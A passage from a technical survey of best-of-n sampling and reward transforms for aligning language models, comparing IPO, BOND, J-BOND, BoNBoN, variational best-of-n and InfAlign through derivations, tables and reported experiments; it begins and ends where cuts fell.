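The difference in win rate is also small. At a KL divergence of 0.636, the optimal policy wins 80.4 percent of comparisons, while best-of-n wins 80 percent. The difference is largest at n = 2, where it is still less than one percentage point. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal.

The gap closes as n grows because a strong policy's responses mostly have quantiles near 1, where log u is almost exactly u − 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, so log u and u are nearly equivalent rewards in that region.

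Beirami and colleagues analyse a rule that keeps drawing until a response scores above a fixed threshold. At the same win rate, this rule has a higher KL divergence than best-of-n. If a share w of reference responses pass the threshold, the win rate is 1 − w/2 and the KL divergence is log(1/w). To match best-of-4's win rate of 0.8, the rule needs w = 0.4, which gives a divergence of 0.916, about 44% more than best-of-4. It needs fewer draws, 2.5 on average instead of 4.

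### The link to IPO

Training on u has a precedent in a method that starts from preferences instead of scores. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study a family of objectives of the form

(average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy in training, y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and the Bradley-Terry formula holds, Ψ turns the preference probability back into the score difference r(y) − r(y′), and the objective matches that of ordinary RLHF. If Ψ is the identity, the objective is the average preference probability minus the KL penalty. This version is called IPO, for identity preference optimization.

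If reward model scores decide each comparison, with ties counted as half a win, and the comparison responses come from the reference policy, then the average preference for y is u(x, y) and IPO's objective is the win rate minus the KL penalty. In general, IPO uses the preferences of human raters, who may disagree with one another, and its comparison policy need not be the reference policy. Its optimum then differs from the policy in the table.

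Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues chose the identity because it is bounded. If every rater prefers y to y′, then log(p/(1 − p)) is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces y′, however large β is. Unanimous preferences can occur by chance when a dataset contains only a few ratings of each pair. With the identity, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This factor is about 120 when β is set so that the optimal policy has a win rate of 0.8.

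### What the logarithm does to poor and excellent responses

With log u as the reward, where u is a response's quantile, a model gains more from avoiding poor responses than from producing excellent ones. Moving a response from u = 0.1 to u = 0.2 raises log u by 0.69, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by only 0.12. If the reward were u itself, both improvements would count equally.

The effect shows up when best-of-4 and the optimal policy have the same win rate of 0.8. The table gives the factor by which each policy multiplies a response's reference probability:

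| Quantile u | Best-of-4 | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.84 |

Responses from the bottom tenth of the reference distribution make up 0.01 percent of best-of-4's output and 0.5 percent of the optimal policy's. For the top tenth, the shares are 34 and 38 percent. Some of best-of-4's KL divergence comes from removing the last poor responses, which adds little to the win rate because they were already rare.

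That is a flaw only if the win rate is the right goal. A narrow loss and a disastrous response each count as one lost comparison in the win rate. A developer who worries mainly about disasters may well prefer the logarithm, which requires only 0.019 more KL divergence at this win rate. That preference would change if the developer planned to select among several of the trained model's responses at deployment, because other transforms are then optimal.

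### Best-of-n and the raw score

Some developers care about the average raw score rather than the win rate. For them, best-of-n is generally not the optimal policy, but it can be close to it.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simplified language model that draws each of its m tokens independently, with a reward that adds up a contribution from each token. The paper lets n grow exponentially with the length of the response, n = exp(mδ), and compares best-of-n with the optimal policy at a KL divergence of mδ. For long responses, both policies concentrate on responses with nearly the same mix of tokens, so their average rewards converge. The paper also shows that if a policy within the KL limit has an average reward ε below the optimum, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β.

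Real language models do not draw tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They prove that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy, divided by the length of the response, tends to zero. The proof still requires the reward to be a sum of local contributions and n to grow exponentially with response length. With δ = 0.1 and a response of 200 tokens, n would be exp(20), or about 485 million. The theorem makes the good performance of best-of-n less surprising, but it does not cover small values of n such as 16.

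Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that, for a response of fixed length with continuous scores, the two policies are identical if and only if the raw score equals b + s · log u, for some constant b and some positive constant s. For d equally likely responses with scores of this form, the KL divergence between the policies is small but nonzero, and it shrinks as 1/d². With n = 10 and d = 100, it is about 0.00002.

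For other score distributions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves approximately like the optimal policy for raw scores with β ≈ σ/√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores. The same n therefore corresponds to a larger β on prompts with widely spread scores, so best-of-n avoids the problem of a single β having a much stronger effect on some prompts than on others.

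### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) changes the selection step. The developer still draws n responses but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives the reference policy. As n grows with λ fixed, the output approaches the optimal policy with β = λ, and the KL divergence from that policy to soft best-of-n is at most

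log(1 + CV²/n)

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/λ) across reference responses, divided by its mean. The divergence thus falls at least as fast as 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general.

The bound holds for any reward, so a developer could use the quantile u as r and approach the policy with the best win rate without any training. When the optimal policy has a win rate of 0.8, CV² is about 1.44. If the developer knows the quantiles exactly, 14 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.1, and about 140 guarantee one below 0.01.

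Soft best-of-n can improve win rate only slightly, because best-of-4 is already so close to the optimum. It is more useful for raw scores. In the paper's example, a prompt has three possible responses with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n stays clearly below the best achievable trade-off between score and KL divergence until n reaches about 50, while soft best-of-n comes close to it for every n shown. A prompt with only three possible responses is far from the conditions under which best-of-n is nearly optimal, so we can infer little about long text from this example.

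### When the reward model makes mistakes

All these results use the same reward model to select responses and to measure success. Sriraman and Block study how best-of-n performs when the win rate depends on the true order of quality and the reward model only approximates that order. They measure the reward model's error as its average disagreement with the true order on pairs of reference responses, where a reversed pair counts as 1 and a pair tied in only one of the two orders counts as 1/2. They prove that if this error is small and the developer tunes n, best-of-n achieves the best win rate that any method can guarantee by sampling from the reference policy and scoring the samples, and does so with no more samples than necessary.

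The earlier paper *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* was less favourable, finding best-of-n optimal only under strict conditions on how well the reference policy covers good responses. It measured success by the average true reward and the reward model's error by squared differences in score. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n selects. The two results are compatible because they concern different goals and measures of error. Sriraman and Block's guarantee also depends on the choice of n, because with a very large n, best-of-n still selects responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

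## Training a model to reproduce best-of-n samples

Best-of-16 sampling generates sixteen responses for every one that the user reads. A developer can move this extra computation to training through distillation, which teaches a model to produce in one attempt what the reference policy produces as the best of n attempts. The trained model takes no more compute to run than the reference policy.

BOND, BoNBoN and variational best-of-n, all from the summer of 2024, are algorithms that distil best-of-n sampling. They target the distribution derived above, π_n(y | x) = n · u^(n−1) · π_ref(y | x), but measure the distance to it differently. As a result, they need different samples, and some depend more than others on an accurate estimate of the quantile u.

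### BOND: two directions of the KL divergence

Sessa and colleagues measure the distance with the KL divergence, whose value depends on which distribution supplies the responses. The forward divergence, KL(π_n ‖ π), averages over best-of-n responses. Only one part of it depends on the model π, so minimizing it means minimizing

−log π(y | x), averaged over best-of-n responses y

In practice, a developer draws n reference responses, keeps the winner and trains the model to predict its text, as in ordinary supervised training.

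The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_n), averages over the model's own responses. Inserting the formula for π_n gives

KL(π ‖ π_n) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (n − 1) · (average of log u) − log n

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing the KL-regularized objective with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Sessa and colleagues do so with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a response, computes its return and changes the response's probability in proportion. The return here is

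log u(x, y) − log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) / (n − 1)

They subtract the average return of the other responses in the batch, which reduces the noise in the updates.

The two directions penalize different mistakes. Suppose best-of-n returns good responses in two styles, A and B, and occasionally a poor response. Two imperfect models try to imitate it:

| | Style A | Style B | Poor | Forward KL | Backward KL |
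|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Broad model | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The forward divergence favours the broad model, although a quarter of its responses are poor. The backward divergence favours the narrow model, although it has almost stopped using style B. BOND therefore minimizes a weighted mixture known as the Jeffreys divergence:

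(1 − w) · KL(π_n ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_n)

Sessa and colleagues tested the mixture on the XSum summarization task with T5, an older Google language model. They trained with n = 4, 8 and 16, each at w = 0, 0.5 and 1, and estimated every quantile from 16 reference samples. The even mixture (w = 0.5) reduced both divergences, while minimizing only one left the other higher. It also raised the average log quantile about as much as minimizing the backward divergence alone, and more than supervised training on the winners. As in the test of the quantile classifier, the evaluation used only 32 reference samples per prompt, so it measures the highest quantiles coarsely.

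### A reference that moves

Choosing n in advance is difficult. A large n requires many samples and accurate quantiles, and it can lead the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A small n limits how much the model can improve.

BOND gets around this by repeating best-of-2 training. Once a model has learned best-of-2 sampling exactly, a developer can make it the new reference and train it to imitate best-of-2 sampling from its own responses. Sessa and colleagues call this moving reference the anchor. The second round amounts to best-of-4 sampling, because the better of two best-of-2 responses is the best of four original responses. After M rounds, the model matches best-of-2^M sampling from the original reference policy. Ten rounds therefore reach best-of-1,024, though each round only imitates a choice between two responses.

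Moving the reference to a best-of-m anchor also reduces the saturation described earlier, in which most responses outscore every reference sample. A response at quantile u under the original reference policy is at quantile u^m under the anchor. For example, responses at quantiles 0.99 and 0.999 are hard to tell apart with a handful of samples from the original policy, but under a best-of-64 anchor their quantiles are 0.53 and 0.94.

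On XSum, Sessa and colleagues compared moving anchors, updated every 1,000 steps, with fixed references. With a fixed reference and n = 4, 8 or 16, the reward stopped improving, and it stopped earliest for the smallest n. With a moving anchor and n = 2 or 4, the reward kept improving, and the log quantile at a given KL divergence was essentially the same as with a fixed reference.

The rule of 2^M assumes that each round succeeds completely, but in practice errors can build up from one round to the next. The procedure also has no natural end, so the developer has to decide when to stop instead of choosing n.

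### J-BOND on Gemma models

J-BOND is the practical version, with n = 2 and an anchor that moves at every step. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The model in training generates one response and the anchor generates two.
2. Supervised training makes the better anchor response more likely.
3. The model's own response gets the two-sample reward described earlier, a penalty if it scores below both anchor responses and zero otherwise. Its log probability ratio to the anchor is subtracted, and a REINFORCE update follows.
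4. The anchor's weights move slightly towards the model's weights.

In the main experiments, the new anchor was 98 percent the old anchor and 2 percent the current model, which moves the anchor about as fast as copying the model every 50 steps. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, gradual updates gave the same reward as copying but a noticeably lower KL divergence from the original reference policy. Sessa and colleagues also tried five values of w on this model, and the even mixture had the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

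Experiments with the 2-billion-parameter model tested the other settings. A faster-moving anchor made the reward rise faster. An additional KL penalty towards the anchor slowed the model's movement but could improve the trade-off.

The main comparison, on the 7-billion-parameter model, was between J-BOND and REINFORCE trained on raw reward model scores at four penalty strengths (β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1). REINFORCE's results depended heavily on β. J-BOND's reward rose steadily and was higher at a given KL divergence than in any of the four REINFORCE runs. Its KL divergence grew linearly during training, which fits the theory, since each doubling of a large n adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence of best-of-n.

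Sessa and colleagues then took the best checkpoint of each method and tested it on general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

Gemini, another Google model, also scored the responses against those of three Mistral models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. J-BOND led REINFORCE by only 0.01 to 0.03 points, and the paper reports no error bars for these scores.

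J-BOND worked better than REINFORCE, but the comparison doesn't show that the quantile was responsible. J-BOND also added supervised training on winning responses and a moving anchor, and it generated three responses per prompt to REINFORCE's two.

Google also used J-BOND for released models. The July 2024 version of the paper by Sessa and colleagues lists Gemma 1.1 (2 and 7 billion parameters), RecurrentGemma (2 and 9 billion) and the programming model CodeGemma 1.1.

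### BoNBoN: the best and the worst of n

BoNBoN requires no sampling during training. Gui and colleagues draw n reference responses per prompt beforehand and keep the best one, y_b, and the worst one, y_w. One part of the loss is the supervised term −log π(y_b | x). The other compares the pair:

[ log( π(y_b | x) / π(y_w | x) ) − log( π_ref(y_b | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − T_n ]²

T_n = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

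The two logarithms measure how much training has raised the log odds of the best response against the worst. T_n is the average increase in these log odds under best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n · u^(n−1), so the log odds rise by (n − 1) · (log u_b − log u_w). The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n responses and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The difference between these averages is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), and T_n is n − 1 times this difference.

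For n = 8, the target is 18.15, so training should multiply the odds of the best response relative to the worst by about 76 million. This factor is so large because best-of-8 sampling almost never returns a response as bad as the worst of eight.

Gui and colleagues describe both parts of the loss as targeting the best-of-n policy. This is only approximately true of the pair loss, because best-of-n sampling raises the log odds by different amounts for different pairs. With n = 8, the increase is 8.1 for a pair at quantiles 0.95 and 0.3, and 26.6 for a pair at 0.9 and 0.02, but the loss pulls both towards the average, 18.15. For n = 2, the pair loss is lowest when the model is proportional to π_ref · exp(2u). This is the optimal policy for a reward of u with β = 1/2, and its win rate is 65.7 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for best-of-2.

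A more serious weakness of the pair loss is that it controls only the ratio of the two probabilities. A model can satisfy it by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. The lost probability goes to other responses, which Gui and colleagues found tended to be very long. The supervised term counteracts this by keeping the best response likely. BoNBoN's total loss is 0.005 times the supervised term plus 0.995 times the pair loss, which makes the two contribute about equally.

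The experiments used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and n = 8, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The baselines were IPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which both train on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. BoNBoN had a higher win rate than either at a given KL divergence or change in response length. DPO and IPO could reach comparable win rates, but some of those models wrote responses nearly twice as long. Supervised training on the winners alone barely improved on the reference policy. Other values of the target gave either lower win rates or larger changes in length than T_n.

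The same reward model ranked the training responses and evaluated the results. The experiments therefore show that BoNBoN imitates best-of-8 sampling well, but not that people would prefer its responses.

### Variational best-of-n

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimize only the backward divergence and keep the reference policy fixed. Their objective is to maximize

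(average of log π_n(y | x) over the model's responses) + (entropy of π)

The entropy is the average of −log π(y | x), and it is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. For π_n, they use a formula equivalent to the exact one given earlier, which allows for repeated responses. They also derive a simpler lower bound on the objective, apart from a constant the same as BOND's backward part:

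(n − 1) · (average of log F) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here F is the share of reference responses that score strictly lower than y. Models trained on the lower bound performed about as well as models trained on the exact objective. Amini and colleagues trained the models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model.

This method depends on log F, so the quantile estimate matters more than in the other two methods. Amini and colleagues used 200 reference samples per prompt in the summarization experiment and fitted a smooth exponential curve to the estimates. Such a curve avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but its values depend on the distances between scores as well as their order.

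One statistical test of how many samples are enough compared estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 600, for 5,000 prompts. It found a difference for 6.1 percent of prompts with 5 samples, 1.1 percent with 100 and none with 250. The low figure for 5 samples is weak evidence of accuracy, because the test can rarely detect a difference with so few samples. In a more direct test, models were trained with n = 10 and varying numbers of samples. More samples generally helped, but 32 were competitive with larger numbers and took only ten minutes to prepare on one graphics processor.

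The first task was to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write positive film reviews. Amini and colleagues ran each training method 32 or 33 times with different settings. They then counted the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence, and repeated the count with win rate in place of reward:

| Method | Share of best runs, by win rate | Share of best runs, by average reward |
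|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on raw scores | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

PPO on raw scores did much better when measured by average score, as expected from its objective. Best-of-n sampling itself still had the best trade-off.

The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and n = 100. A separate, larger reward model evaluated the summaries. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.75 and 1 the two were about equal, while DPO and BoNBoN became much worse. PPO ran at only one penalty strength, so a better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap.

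BoNBoN did poorly here, whereas Gui and colleagues found it far better than DPO. The choice of n may partly explain the difference. Gui and colleagues used n = 8, while Amini and colleagues went up to n = 512 on the film reviews. At n = 512, T_n is about 3,480, and a model would have to change its probabilities enormously to approach that value.

### Samples, quantiles and stability

| | BoNBoN | Variational best-of-n | J-BOND |
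|---|---|---|---|
| Reference responses per prompt | n, once | 32 to 200, once | 2 at every visit |
| New responses from the model in training | None | 1 at every visit | 1 at every visit |
| Use of the quantile | Only to find the best and worst | Estimates log u directly | Checks for a score below both samples |
| Strength of training | Fixed by n | Fixed by n | Grows until the developer stops |

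BoNBoN is the simplest to run because it needs neither reinforcement learning nor a numerical quantile. It takes more compute as n grows, whereas variational best-of-n can use the same stored samples for any n. J-BOND draws two anchor samples each time it visits a prompt, so it would need a hundred visits to the same prompt to collect 200. Sessa and colleagues argue that estimating quantiles from many samples is impractical with millions of prompts.

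They also compared J-BOND with their own version of variational best-of-n on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, for five values of n from 4 to 512. J-BOND had the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. But their version of variational best-of-n used J-BOND's two-sample reward instead of a proper quantile estimate, which puts a fixed reference at a disadvantage. A model as good as best-of-n scores below both of two original reference samples with probability 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)). For n = 64 this is about once in 2,100 responses, so the model almost never receives a penalty to learn from. With J-BOND's moving anchor, even a model that matches best-of-2 sampling from the anchor is penalized on average for one response in six. The result supports using a moving anchor when reference samples are scarce, but it doesn't show how variational best-of-n would perform with 200 samples.

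### Use since 2024

The comparisons above used GPT-2, T5, Pythia and the first generation of Gemma, which are all far weaker than current models. The strongest baseline was usually PPO, REINFORCE or DPO.

Google still used BOND in a later generation of released models. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters used "improved versions" of BOND and of two methods that average the weights of several reward models or policies. The rewards came from reward models trained on human feedback, from running code and from known answers to mathematics problems, so Google did not use BOND only with learned scores. The report credits the new training recipe with gains in mathematics, coding and chat. That recipe also included distillation from a larger model, so the gains are weak evidence about BOND by itself. Google has since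 released another generation, which El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Gemma 4 Technical Report*.

Much of the field has moved to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls the most popular reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning tasks. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains, GRPO samples a group of G responses from the model in training and gives each the advantage

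(score − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

GRPO computes the advantage by comparing the model's responses with one another, so it needs no reference responses for this step. Its comparison group improves along with the model, as J-BOND's anchor does. But GRPO doesn't target a best-of-n distribution, and its advantage preserves the relative distances between scores.

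The shift also reflects a change in rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained with a variant of GRPO, explains that a program can check the answer to every training prompt, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise might dominate training. A correct answer then earns the same reward on every prompt, which removes one of the main reasons for converting scores to quantiles. That reason still applies to open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer. There seems to be no published comparison of BOND and GRPO in that setting with the same reward model and the same number of generated responses.

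## Choosing the transform for the way responses are selected at deployment

Distillation produces a model that needs to generate only one response. Many systems still draw several responses at deployment and select one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that developers of such systems can keep the selection step and train the model for it.

Which model is best can depend on whether it returns a single response or the best of several. Suppose that on some prompt model A always produces a response at quantile 0.85 of the reference distribution, while model B produces responses at quantiles 0.99 and 0.4 with equal probability. With one response each, A beats the reference policy 85 percent of the time and B 69.5 percent. Now let every model, including the reference policy, return the best of four responses. A wins only 0.85⁴, or 52 percent, of the time because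 its four responses are equally good, while the reference policy improves by choosing the best of its four. B wins 90 percent of the time because its four responses almost always include one at 0.99.

Training on the quantile u, which scores each response separately, favours A. InfAlign (Balashankar et al.) looks for a transform of the reward that would make the same training favour B.

### The objective and the coupled equations

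They describe selection as a procedure T, which turns a policy's distribution over responses into the distribution that users see. The objective is

(win rate of T(π) against T(π_ref)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The two policies are compared after the same selection procedure, but the KL penalty applies to them before selection. Balashankar and colleagues apply it there because developers may also use the model without selection for other tasks, and it should still do those tasks well.

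Their first lemma says that for any procedure, some reward R makes the ordinary KL-regularized objective produce the optimal policy. The proof takes one line. Call the optimal policy π⋆ and set

R(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Training on R gives a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β), which is π⋆. A developer can therefore keep existing training software and change only the reward. However, the lemma doesn't provide a way to find that reward, because the formula for R contains π⋆, the policy the developer is looking for.

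A theorem goes further and gives two equations that the reward and the policy must satisfy together:

π⋆(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

R(x, y) = ∂(win rate of T(π) against T(π_ref)) / ∂π(y | x), evaluated at π = π⋆

The second equation sets a response's reward to its marginal contribution, which is how fast the win rate after selection rises as the response becomes more likely. Without selection, this contribution is u(x, y), and the objective is the same as IPO's with the identity transform. Under best-of-4, the contribution also depends on the policy's other responses. A fairly good response adds little if the model usually draws a better one alongside it.

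The reward and the policy thus depend on each other. One could start from the reference policy, compute R, update the policy and repeat, but this is impractical for a language model because computing each reward requires summing over all possible responses. Balashankar and colleagues also note that the loop might not reach the optimum.

### From text to a single number

The problem becomes manageable when selection depends only on quantiles. Balashankar and colleagues call a procedure calibrated if it multiplies each response's probability by a function g of the response's quantile among the policy's own responses, then normalizes. Best-of-N has g(q) = q^(N−1). Worst-of-N, which keeps the lowest-scoring of N responses, has g(q) = (1 − q)^(N−1). It models a user who resamples until a bad response appears.

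For calibrated procedures, the win rate and the KL divergence of the trained policy do not depend on the reward model or the reference policy. The reason is that reference responses always have uniformly distributed quantiles. Training on Φ(u) therefore gives a policy whose quantiles have a density proportional to exp(Φ(u)/β). The share of its responses at or below quantile u is

F(u) = ∫₀ᵘ exp(Φ(v)/β) dv / ∫₀¹ exp(Φ(v)/β) dv

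Neither the reward model nor the reference policy appears in F. The best of N responses from the trained policy lies at or below u with probability F(u)^N, and the reference policy's best has density N·u^(N−1). Putting the two together, and doing the same for the worst response, gives

best-of-N win rate = 1 − N ∫₀¹ F(u)^N · u^(N−1) du

worst-of-N win rate = N ∫₀¹ (1 − F(u))^N · (1 − u)^(N−1) du

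A developer can evaluate these integrals numerically for any transform and any β, and so compare transforms without training a model. The comparison assumes continuous scores, exact quantiles and training that reaches the optimum.

### The shape of the transform for four samples

On the quantile scale, the marginal contribution under best-of-N becomes

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv

The transform's slope at u is N · F(u)^(N−1) · N·u^(N−1). Moving a response slightly upwards from u changes the outcome only if the model's other N − 1 draws are all worse and the reference policy's best response lies right at u. The first condition has probability F(u)^(N−1), and the second has density N·u^(N−1). The remaining factor of N is there because any of the model's N draws could be the one that moves.

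At the start of training, the model is the reference policy, so F(v) = v. For N = 4 the first iteration gives

Φ(u) = −16 ∫ᵤ¹ v⁶ dv = −(16/7)(1 − u⁷)

The same calculation for worst-of-4 gives the mirror image, up to sign and a constant:

Φ(u) = −(16/7)(1 − u)⁷

| Quantile u | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.29 | −2.29 |
| 0.1 | −2.29 | −1.09 |
| 0.5 | −2.27 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | −1.19 | −0.00 |
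| 1 | 0 | 0 |

For best-of-4, the transform is nearly flat until the upper quantiles. Improving a response from the bottom to the median adds 0.02 to its reward, while improving it from the 0.9 quantile to the top adds 1.19, more than half of the range. Poor responses do little harm because the selection step discards them. For worst-of-4, nearly all of the reward comes from avoiding the bottom of the distribution, and an excellent response gets no more reward than a decent one.

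These are only first iterations. Once the model improves, F(v) falls below v, and the factor F(v)³ shrinks everywhere except near the top, so the best-of-4 transform becomes steeper there. Balashankar and colleagues repeat the calculation until the transform and the policy stop changing. The resulting fixed-point transform depends on both N and β, so for training they use a simpler family:

Φ(u) = exp(tu) for t > 0, and −exp(tu) for t < 0

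The constant t controls how strongly the reward concentrates at one end. With t = 10, 63 percent of the total rise happens between u = 0.9 and u = 1, compared with 40 percent for t = 5 and 52 percent for the first iteration above. In the numerical comparison, t = 5 came close to the fixed-point transform for best-of-2, and t = 10 came close for best-of-4. For worst-of-2 and worst-of-4, the values were −5 and −10.

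The integrals also show how much the choice matters. The next table holds the KL divergence at 0.636, the value for best-of-4 sampling from the reference policy, and adjusts β for each transform to reach it:

| Transform | Single response | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log u | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| u | 80% | 83% | 92% |
| exp(10u) | 74% | 90% | 70% |
| −exp(−10u) | 77% | 72% | 97% |

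Each column gives the win rate against the reference policy when both policies use that column's selection procedure. The logarithm's best-of-4 figure follows from the fact that, at this divergence, its policy matches best-of-4 sampling from the reference policy. Selecting the best of four of its responses is therefore equivalent to best-of-16 sampling from the reference policy, which beats best-of-4 from the reference policy with probability 16/(16 + 4).

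The policy trained on exp(10u) resembles model B. About half of its responses lie above quantile 0.9, but it still produces the worst responses at 46 percent of the reference policy's rate. Four draws include at least one response above 0.9 about 94 percent of the time. If the developer later removes the selection step, users see the poor responses, and the win rate is 6 points lower than with the identity transform. The transform for worst-of-4 removes poor responses thoroughly but produces fewer outstanding ones, so best-of-four selection improves the resulting policy less than it improves the reference policy.

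### Calibrate, transform, train

The practical algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate the quantile of each response from K stored reference scores for the same prompt.
2. Apply the transform Φ to the estimated quantile.
3. Train with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, here PPO, using the transformed quantile as the reward.

Transforming the estimated quantile makes its accuracy more important. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses another convex transform based on win rates and finds that errors in the estimated quantile matter little in the lower and middle range but are amplified towards the top, where the transform is steepest.

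Balashankar and colleagues tested the algorithm on PaLM-2 S, a Google model from 2023, with K = 100. They used three sets of human preference data: Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and summaries of Reddit posts. The baselines were PPO on raw scores, IPO, BOND and BoNBoN, and they ran every method at several values of β. A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged the responses. Its verdicts matched human labels in 76 to 78 percent of cases, about as often as human raters agree with each other on these tasks.

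In the first test, which used single responses and the identity transform, InfAlign had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the baselines on both dialogue datasets, and about the same trade-off on summaries. Calibration was therefore useful even without a transform designed for response selection.

With t = 10, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3 percent higher than the best baseline's on helpfulness and up to 8 percent higher on summaries. With t = −10, the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness was up to 5 percent higher. The description of the harmlessness result mentions calibration on each prompt's median reward, not its full set of quantiles, so the cause of the gain is less clear.

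These differences are much smaller than the table of integrals suggests. Judge errors explain part of this, because a judge that picks the wrong response at random in 23 percent of comparisons shrinks every true difference in win rate by about half. Errors in the estimated quantiles and imperfect training probably shrink the differences further.

Random errors by the judge would make a real gain harder to detect, but systematic errors could make a gain appear where there is none. The judge and the reward model belong to the same PaLM-2 family and were trained on the same preference datasets, so they may both favor certain phrasings that people do not care about. Using human raters or a judge from another developer would have made the test stronger.

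Balashankar and colleagues also compared InfAlign with GRPO, using 100 responses per prompt for both. They limited GRPO to two passes through the data, to keep the total number of scored responses equal, and kept its base policy fixed. The two methods performed similarly for single responses, and InfAlign performed better for best-of-4. This is expected because GRPO's advantage doesn't account for later selection. But GRPO normally runs for longer and updates its base policy, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a full GRPO run would perform.

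### When deployment differs from the plan

The theory assumes that the developer knows N in advance, but a wrong guess did little harm in the experiments. On helpfulness, t = 5 did better for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4, as the integrals predict, but both beat all the baselines at N = 2, 4 and 32. The exponential transforms also beat the baselines when the system kept drawing until a response scored above the reference policy's 85th percentile, with a limit of 32 attempts. This matters because the number of draws may vary in practice. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), for example, starts from the observation that each further response adds less reward while the total compute used for generation keeps rising.

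A more serious assumption is that the same reward model supplies the training reward, selects among the N responses and decides which policy wins. Any response that it overrates is therefore favoured in both training and selection. In the example with exp(10u), training makes responses at the very top of the ranking about 14.5 times as likely as under the reference policy, and best-of-4 selection multiplies this by another 4, for a total of 58. With the logarithm, the total is 16. Sriraman and Block prove a lemma that bounds how much the win rate can fall when it is measured with the true reward model instead of the learned one, based on how often the two disagree about pairs of responses. Even rare disagreements can substantially lower the win rate if they concern the responses that training and selection have made 58 times as likely.

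### Correct or incorrect answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final result, so the reward need not come from the model that selects the response. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for this setting. In one version, a learned verifier selected one of 32 responses, and the model received a reward only if that response was correct, however highly the verifier had scored it.

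On the MATH benchmark, this raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 26.8 to 30.8 percent when the verifier selected from 32 responses. Versions that used the true answer for selection during training improved much less on this measure, but did better on pass@32, raising the probability that at least one of 32 responses is correct from 60 to 67 percent. Chow and colleagues conclude that training should use the same verifier as deployment. Their results support separating the selector from the reward, but no program can supply the true reward for open-ended chat.

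There is another difference from InfAlign. Chow and colleagues use no KL penalty, and Balashankar and colleagues object that the optimum is then degenerate. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

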